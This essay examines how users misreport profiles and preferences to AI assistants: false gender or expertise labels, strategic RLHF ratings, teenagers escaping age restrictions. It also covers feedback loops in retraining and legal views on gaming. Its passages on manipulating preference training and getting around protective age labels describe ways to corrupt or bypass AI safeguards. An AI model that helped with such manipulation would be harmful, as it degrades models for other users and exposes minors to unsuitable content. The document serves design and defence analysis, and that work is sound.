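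In both cases the readers were human employers, and no company retrained a model. But in the Freelancer.com data, a cue lost much of its value within months, and part of the harm fell on people who hadn't used the new tool.

Vocabulary can change just as fast. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified "delve" and "intricate" as words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific papers and found that both became less common almost immediately. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think authors were avoiding the publicised words, because the decline came too early for a new version of ChatGPT to explain it.

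*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examined papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reaches a less certain conclusion. Of 17 words typical of AI writing, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and 7 of those later fell below their original level. Researchers may have learned to avoid them, or newer models may have stopped producing them. If the cues a company used to classify its users faded, it would also struggle to tell why, because users might be hiding something or might just have switched to a different writing tool.

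### Honest ratings under a false profile

Assistants learn from people's judgements as well as what they write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The company then trains the assistant to give answers the reward model scores highly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of this loop. Meta released eight successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and used conversations with each version to help train later ones. It also recorded whether people gave a thumbs-up or carried on chatting within ten minutes, but found such signals noisy and used them only to help select training examples. Trained annotators supplied the main preference data. This limits what a strategic user can achieve with a thumbs-up,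 but the annotators were still judging conversations that users had shaped.

One of the eight versions shows how a model can look good on data from its own loop. The reward model scored this version's answers higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time on users' conversations, but only 44% on internal ones. After release, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the user data and do not suggest that anyone was gaming the system.

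A false profile can distort the next model's training even if the ratings are sincere. Suppose 60 of 100 women want detailed answers, and 40 of those 60 set their gender to male to get them, as one TalkTuner participant did. They like the answers and rate them highly. If the company sorts ratings by profile, it counts these 40 women as satisfied men who like detail. Of the 60 people still listed as women, only 20 want detailed answers, so the next model learns that a third of women want detail, when the real share is 60%. This strengthens the bias that made the 40 women switch, and it affects the women who kept their accurate profiles. No source shows that a company trains on edited profiles this way, so this is a prediction.

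### Ratings as votes

People may also misreport their preferences to influence the next model. Say five people want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and the company aims for the average, 300. If the person who wants 500 words claims to want 1,500, the average rises to 500. If the company used the median instead, the target would stay at 300 despite the false claim.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods of learning from people with different preferences are vulnerable to strategic raters. In the worst case, one such rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. But with *k* raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can produce a model that serves them only 1/*k* as well as the best possible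 one. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based rule that nearly removes the incentive, provided that each rater has judged a wide enough range of answers.

These theorems are about worst cases and don't show how often raters lie. One user among millions has little influence on a shared model, so an organised group has more reason to lie than an individual does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the incentive also depends on raters understanding how the company combines their answers. A display of the user model wouldn't show them how the answers are combined.

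Unreliable ratings are weak evidence of gaming, because many of them are not strategic. People often answer questions they have no settled opinion on, or interpret the same question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from two datasets changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

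Companies that want to learn from ordinary users have to deal with both careless and dishonest answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting each user's comparisons by an estimate of their quality, based on the difference in ability between the models being compared. This method should catch people who click at random, but someone who judged most answers carefully and lied only about the one thing they wanted to change would be harder to catch.

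### Human writing that already reflects the model

Language models change how people write, even when those people aren't trying to influence a classifier. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked people to write essays and found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. If an assistant infers from a balanced, polished message that the user is cautious and educated, it may be basing that inference partly on another assistant's style.

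People's tastes may drift as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the company trains the next model on those picks, and users gradually come to like whatever the model produces. If the company trains only on those picks, any kind of output with a large enough head start eventually displaces all the others. If it mixes in enough reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The same pattern appeared in small experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, and with image generators.

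Hardt calculates that even a small share of outside data is enough if every training round includes some. When 10% of each new training set is fresh outside data and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real data halves in about seven rounds. If the company also keeps all the old generated text, progress with the same 10% share is far slower, and each halving of the gap multiplies the number of rounds needed by about 1,000.

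Both results assume that the outside data don't depend on the model. Chats typed by humans can still depend on it. If users chose their words while watching a dashboard, their messages are part of D(θ), and adding more of them brings the model closer to how people write for the dashboard. Text from before the dashboard existed, or from people who never had it, would be better outside data, though it gradually becomes dated.

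### From one version to the next

Researchers have measured how people adapt to classifiers, how language models change what people write, and how readers discount a cue that has become easy to produce. Meta has documented retraining on users' conversations. But none of these studies tracks a false self-description from one version of an assistant into the next. We are still inferring from theory that gaming would make the next assistant's user model worse, and by how much.

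A company could test how adapted behaviour affects the next model by withholding the display from a random group of users. It would train one copy of its user model on that group's chats and another on the chats of people who had the display, then compare the two. Cen and colleagues argue that behaviour recorded under one recommendation algorithm may not represent behaviour under another, so the test needs both groups at the same time.

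The company should run the comparison on new people whose age and occupation it has verified. Existing users could make the results misleading, because they may have learned to behave as the model expects. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, a model's predictions come true among the people a company has observed but fail in the wider population.

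## Designs that resist manipulation and designs that permit it

A company can keep edited profiles out of its training data, but it still has to decide how freely people may edit them. Some people will make their labels false if every label is easy to change, but making labels hard to change will leave some people stuck with errors.

### The case for tolerating false settings

Gaming an assistant can help the user, although gaming is commonly portrayed as a threat to online services, as Sax and Wang (2025) observe in *From threat to opportunity*. Users often know better than an assistant what help they need. A beginner in statistics who is about to meet a group of statisticians may set her level to "expert" to see the terms they will use. The label is false, but the answer may suit her. Nobody else has to read it, and she can change the setting back if it doesn't help.

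In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) also argue that gaming supports people's autonomy, because it gives them some control over how a system judges them and lets them protest without waiting for a court or a legislature. When a rumour spread that police were using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock, more than a million users checked in there, which hid the people who had really gone. They also expect people to call gaming "cheating" more readily when the poor do it than when the rich do.

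A false label can even lead to a fairer decision. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes a hypothetical defendant whom a court should release unless she is likely to be violent. The court's software instead predicts whether police will arrest her again for any reason. If she hides a drug addiction, the court makes a better decision from a less accurate prediction. The woman who got better answers from TalkTuner when it treated her as a man was in a similar position, because her gender should not have made her answers worse.

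Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, proposing such a right as a deliberately speculative idea. Under it, gaming would count as a legitimate way to contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. In those fields, though, other people often bear the loss. A customer who tricks an insurer into charging too little leaves the other customers to cover the difference.

### The case for resisting them

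An assistant's answer can also affect someone who never saw the display. Suppose a father claims to be a nurse to get a quick answer about his daughter's medicine. His daughter, who takes the dose, bears the risk he chose. A 14-year-old who gets out of the teen version mostly endangers himself, but parents and lawmakers don't let children his age make all such choices themselves.

False labels also do harm when users compete for something scarce. Suppose a homework assistant refers its weakest students to a human tutor who has 20 places a week. If 10 stronger students pose as beginners, they can take up to half the places from students who need them more.

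Bambauer and Zarsky argue that gaming usually makes a system less accurate and benefits people who game at the expense of those who don't. Gaming takes information and time, so the new errors tend to favour the wealthy and educated. It can also require a willingness to lie. A one-click control makes skill less important, but some people will still refuse to enter something false. If an assistant gives better answers to anyone who claims a degree, people who admit they don't have one get worse answers.

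### Where the legal scholars disagree

Cofone and Strandburg take up Bambauer and Zarsky's list of gaming strategies, but conclude that people can game a system less often, and with less damage, than Bambauer and Zarsky suggest. Both pairs distinguish gaming from real improvement, as Miller and colleagues do.

Bambauer and Zarsky think that everybody games the systems that classify them, and cite students who take crash courses for university entrance tests. Cofone and Strandburg think the opportunities for gaming are limited, partly because many systems combine so many features that changing one achieves little. They also consider false reporting a minor problem, since decision-makers can often check what people say against other records.

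Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming occasionally makes a system more accurate, for instance when a student's clever use of a loophole reveals real talent. Cofone and Strandburg expect it to do so systematically when a system is wrong about a whole group, as when job applicants change their names to avoid racial bias. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Bambauer and Zarsky assume throughout that the system uses lawful and ethical criteria, which excludes many of the cases in which Cofone and Strandburg see a benefit.

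Bambauer and Zarsky differ more clearly from Cofone and Strandburg over secrecy. Bambauer and Zarsky list it among the countermeasures a designer can use, and decline to rank accuracy, autonomy, fairness and efficiency against one another. Cofone and Strandburg distrust organisations that cite gaming as a reason for secrecy, because secrecy also hides bias and poor design. They would identify the details that help people game a system and publish the rest. For example, a bank can name the factors behind a credit decision without giving their weights.

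Neither article is about chatbots. Cofone and Strandburg's argument that gaming is difficult depends on people rarely controlling the data about themselves. An assistant's data consists largely of what its users type, so gaming it is easier than their argument suggests. Bambauer and Zarsky mostly discuss things like loans and jobs, where one person's gain can be another's loss. Giving one user a fuller explanation doesn't deprive other users of anything, so for most labels, gaming an assistant does less harm than their argument suggests.

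### Removing the reason to pretend

Often the easiest remedy is to let people ask for what they want, so that they don't have to imitate the people who get it. A woman who prefers long answers could choose "detailed" without misstating her gender. But users have to find the setting and know what to choose, and a beginner may not realise that an explanation could include a worked example. Settings also become outdated or apply too widely, as when someone who chose brief answers for work gets a brief answer about a diagnosis.

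Preference settings do nothing for people who never open them, so the company also has to stop the assistant from giving some groups worse answers. Then nobody would gain by getting the assistant to label them falsely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke faults) to find out when a system attributes traits such as nationality or religion to its users. The company could then ask the same questions under different labels and compare the answers. If it tested 500 questions under two labels for each of four attributes, it would have 4,000 answers to grade, and it would have to repeat the test for every new model.

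Deciding which differences are justified is harder. A 60-year-old's exercise plan should differ from a 25-year-old's. Suggesting a cheap hotel to someone labelled poor may be considerate, but telling that person there are no direct flights to Hawaii is not. Removing every difference would make the assistant worse for people who want it to consider their age or budget.

Some people would have a reason to lie even to a perfectly fair assistant, because some labels restrict what they can do. The company can keep these protective labels separate from the ones it uses for personalisation. A minor could then ask for adult-level maths explanations, and the restrictions on minors would still apply. If both kinds of label used the same record, users could get around the restrictions by changing any preference setting that mentioned age.

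Keeping the protective system separate from personalization means giving up evidence. Suppose a 15-year-old with an adult account enters his real age to get a suitable training plan. If the protective system ignores this, he keeps the adult version even though the company has his real age on file. If it uses the information, other teenagers will learn to enter a false age and will get unsuitable plans. The company could let a stated age add restrictions but never remove them. That would protect this boy, but other teenagers would still learn to enter a false age.

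### Giving reasons and asking for proof

Coarse labels that update slowly are harder to game than live percentages, but they hide gradual errors. A user whose score for "male" rises from 60% to 90% sees the same label throughout.

Showing the reasons for an inference is more useful for finding mistakes. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used the messages behind an inference to decide whether to correct it or restrict its use. Reasons might also make a display less unsettling by making its inferences less surprising. Participants rated their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 for intrusive, surprising inferences and 3.17 for intrusive but unsurprising ones. The study did not test whether seeing the messages raised these ratings.

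The drawback of showing reasons is that users can learn what to avoid. A teenager who reads that they seem to be a minor because of homework questions on 14 evenings knows which questions to stop asking. There is little to exploit when users see only that they seem to like formal English because of three recent letters.

Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants also wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended. Expiry also limits the harm from false labels. If Alice falsely claims to be a pharmacist and the label expires after a day, the assistant won't use it to shorten an answer she needs next month. However, real pharmacists will have to state their profession again each time the label expires.

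For labels that matter more, the company can rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as an official document, but this burdens some people more than others. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that if a system relies more on facts that are hard to change, such as postcode, income or occupation, its errors may shift towards people in poor neighbourhoods and low-paid jobs. People who value their privacy can also suffer. In another of their examples, a school lets applicants decline to state their race. If white applicants often decline because they expect no advantage from answering, the school may treat everyone who declines as white, including minority applicants who only wanted privacy. Adults who won't send ChatGPT a selfie face a similar problem.

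### Letting users dispute an estimate

A user could also dispute a label and offer evidence without proving who they are. Designers of tutoring software have tried this with open learner models, which show students the system's estimate of what they know. Mabbott and Bull, in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, gave students several ways to respond. A student who edits the model has the final word. A student who tries to persuade the system usually answers more questions, and the system decides. In a negotiation, the student and the system give reasons and try to agree.

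In *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, Britland tested free editing with 20 engineering students. They answered questions about the programming language C, then saw six statements about what they believed, each with a rating on a five-point scale that they could change. The system had secretly reversed two of the results, so that one topic the student knew appeared as a misconception and one the student had got wrong appeared as knowledge. Fifteen students at least partly corrected the unflattering error, but none corrected the flattering one.

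By the end, the models listed students as knowing an average of 3.85 of the 6 topics, while the students' answers supported only 2.15. The gap doesn't prove that the students lied. Anyone who corrected only the unflattering error would seem to know one topic too many, and one student looked stronger for that reason alone. Seventeen students read some of the learning material beside the topics, and some said they had edited the model to show what they had just learned. Others may have recognised a correct statement and assumed they had already known it. Eleven had rated their programming above the level their answers showed, and nobody had rated it below.

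Nothing depended on the result, so the experiment is better evidence about honest overconfidence than about gaming. If a grade had been at stake, students would have had another reason to leave the flattering error uncorrected, and the log would have looked the same. Four students disliked being able to change the model without being challenged, and Britland mentions earlier research in which some students considered editing cheating.

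Negotiating with a chatbot brought children's ratings of their own knowledge closer to the system's ratings. In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) asked 25 children aged 10 and 11 to rate their knowledge of six science topics. The children answered questions and could compare their ratings with the system's. About half could also discuss the ratings with a chatbot, which might point out that a child had got three of four questions wrong, then offer more questions.

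Kerly and Bull measured the gap between the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of six topics and added up the gaps. The total averaged 1.74 at first. It fell by 1.35 for children who used the chatbot and by 0.45 for those who could only look. The chatbot group answered fewer questions, an average of 35 compared with 51, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. But the chatbot urged children to settle disagreements and offered to change their rating to match its own, so some may have just given in.

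The children could change their own ratings freely, but the system changed its ratings only when they answered questions. An assistant could also keep two entries, one for what the user says and one for what the evidence supports. Students in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* found a negotiable model useful and enjoyable, so disputing an estimate needn't be tedious. But tutoring systems have an advantage because they can test knowledge by asking questions. An assistant can't establish a user's age with a quiz, and someone posing as a pharmacist could get the answers from another chatbot.

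### What data protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month of asking. Personal data includes opinions and assessments, so a stored label such as "low income" counts. People can also have inaccurate data corrected, and can have the company restrict its use of disputed data while it checks the data's accuracy. California's privacy law also gives rights of access and correction, and it explicitly covers inferences a company draws to build a profile. It is less clear how these rights apply to an estimate that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply.

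The right to correct personal data doesn't entitle users to a more favourable label. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a failed accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers were personal data but that he could not use his data rights to correct the wrong ones. The exam was meant to show what he knew that day, and his mistakes accurately recorded that. By the same reasoning, Alice can insist that a company delete a record of an illness she doesn't have, but not that it label her a pharmacist if she isn't one. It is less clear how this reasoning applies to guesses, because a company that labels a rich user "low income, 80%" might argue that the label accurately records its own estimate.

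The GDPR's duty to explain an automated decision is narrower, mainly covering decisions that a company makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the same court ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough, because people must be able to understand how the company used their data. The court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. That information would help people game the system as much as it would help them correct errors.

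According to Bambauer and Zarsky, American law also makes gaming easier in some areas and harder in others. Rules on credit, insurance and employment often make it easier by requiring transparency or limiting what information companies may collect, while tax and criminal law more often require truthful information.

### Writing style, medical expertise and age

Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 users its estimates of their writing style, medical expertise and age, and lets them change any of them with one click. The numbers below are invented, but the age detector is as accurate as the one in the earlier teen-version example. It finds 90 of the 100 minors and wrongly flags 45 adults.

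| | Writing style | Medical expertise | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that users correct | 150 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct labels that users make false | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Who bears most of the harm | Almost nobody | The user, or someone in their care | The minor |
| Suitable design | Live display, free editing | Free editing, with warnings kept in | Category only, proof needed to leave the teen version |

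The 30 people who changed a correct writing-style label write casually but like formal replies. The company can show them live scores and reasons, because they can't use knowledge of the rule to hurt anyone. It could also rename the setting from "how you write" to "how you want replies written", which would make their choice accurate.

When the assistant classifies medical expertise, 20 professionals it had failed to recognise get shorter answers, and so do 40 laypeople who claim to be professionals. Suppose each person asks ten medical questions a year, and one short answer in a hundred leaves out a warning a layperson needed. The professionals save some reading on 200 answers, but the laypeople miss four warnings, and the harm outweighs the benefit if one of those warnings was about paracetamol.

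Checking users against a professional register would prevent most of this harm, but it would exclude some people who know the subject well. A simpler design lets the label control vocabulary and detail but keeps the warnings in everyone's answers. Professionals then read a sentence they don't need, but users don't have to prove their profession unless the company offers something only to professionals, which would still require a check. The display should show "you told us you are a health professional" without a percentage.

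Letting users correct their age classification with one click frees all 45 wrongly restricted adults, but it also lets 45 minors escape the restrictions, half of those the detector had found. Suppose the company asks for proof of age instead, and 30 of the adults provide it while 2 minors get through with someone else's document. Then 43 more minors stay protected than with one-click editing, and 15 more adults stay restricted. Asking for proof is therefore better unless wrongly restricting an adult is more than about 2.9 times as bad as leaving a minor unprotected.

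The age display should show users their category and how to appeal it, but not the habits used to assign it. If a court ruled that moving an adult to the teen version was serious enough, the company would have to explain more. For exercise plans and similar advice, the company could offer a separate age setting that anyone can edit, as long as changing it never lifts a restriction.
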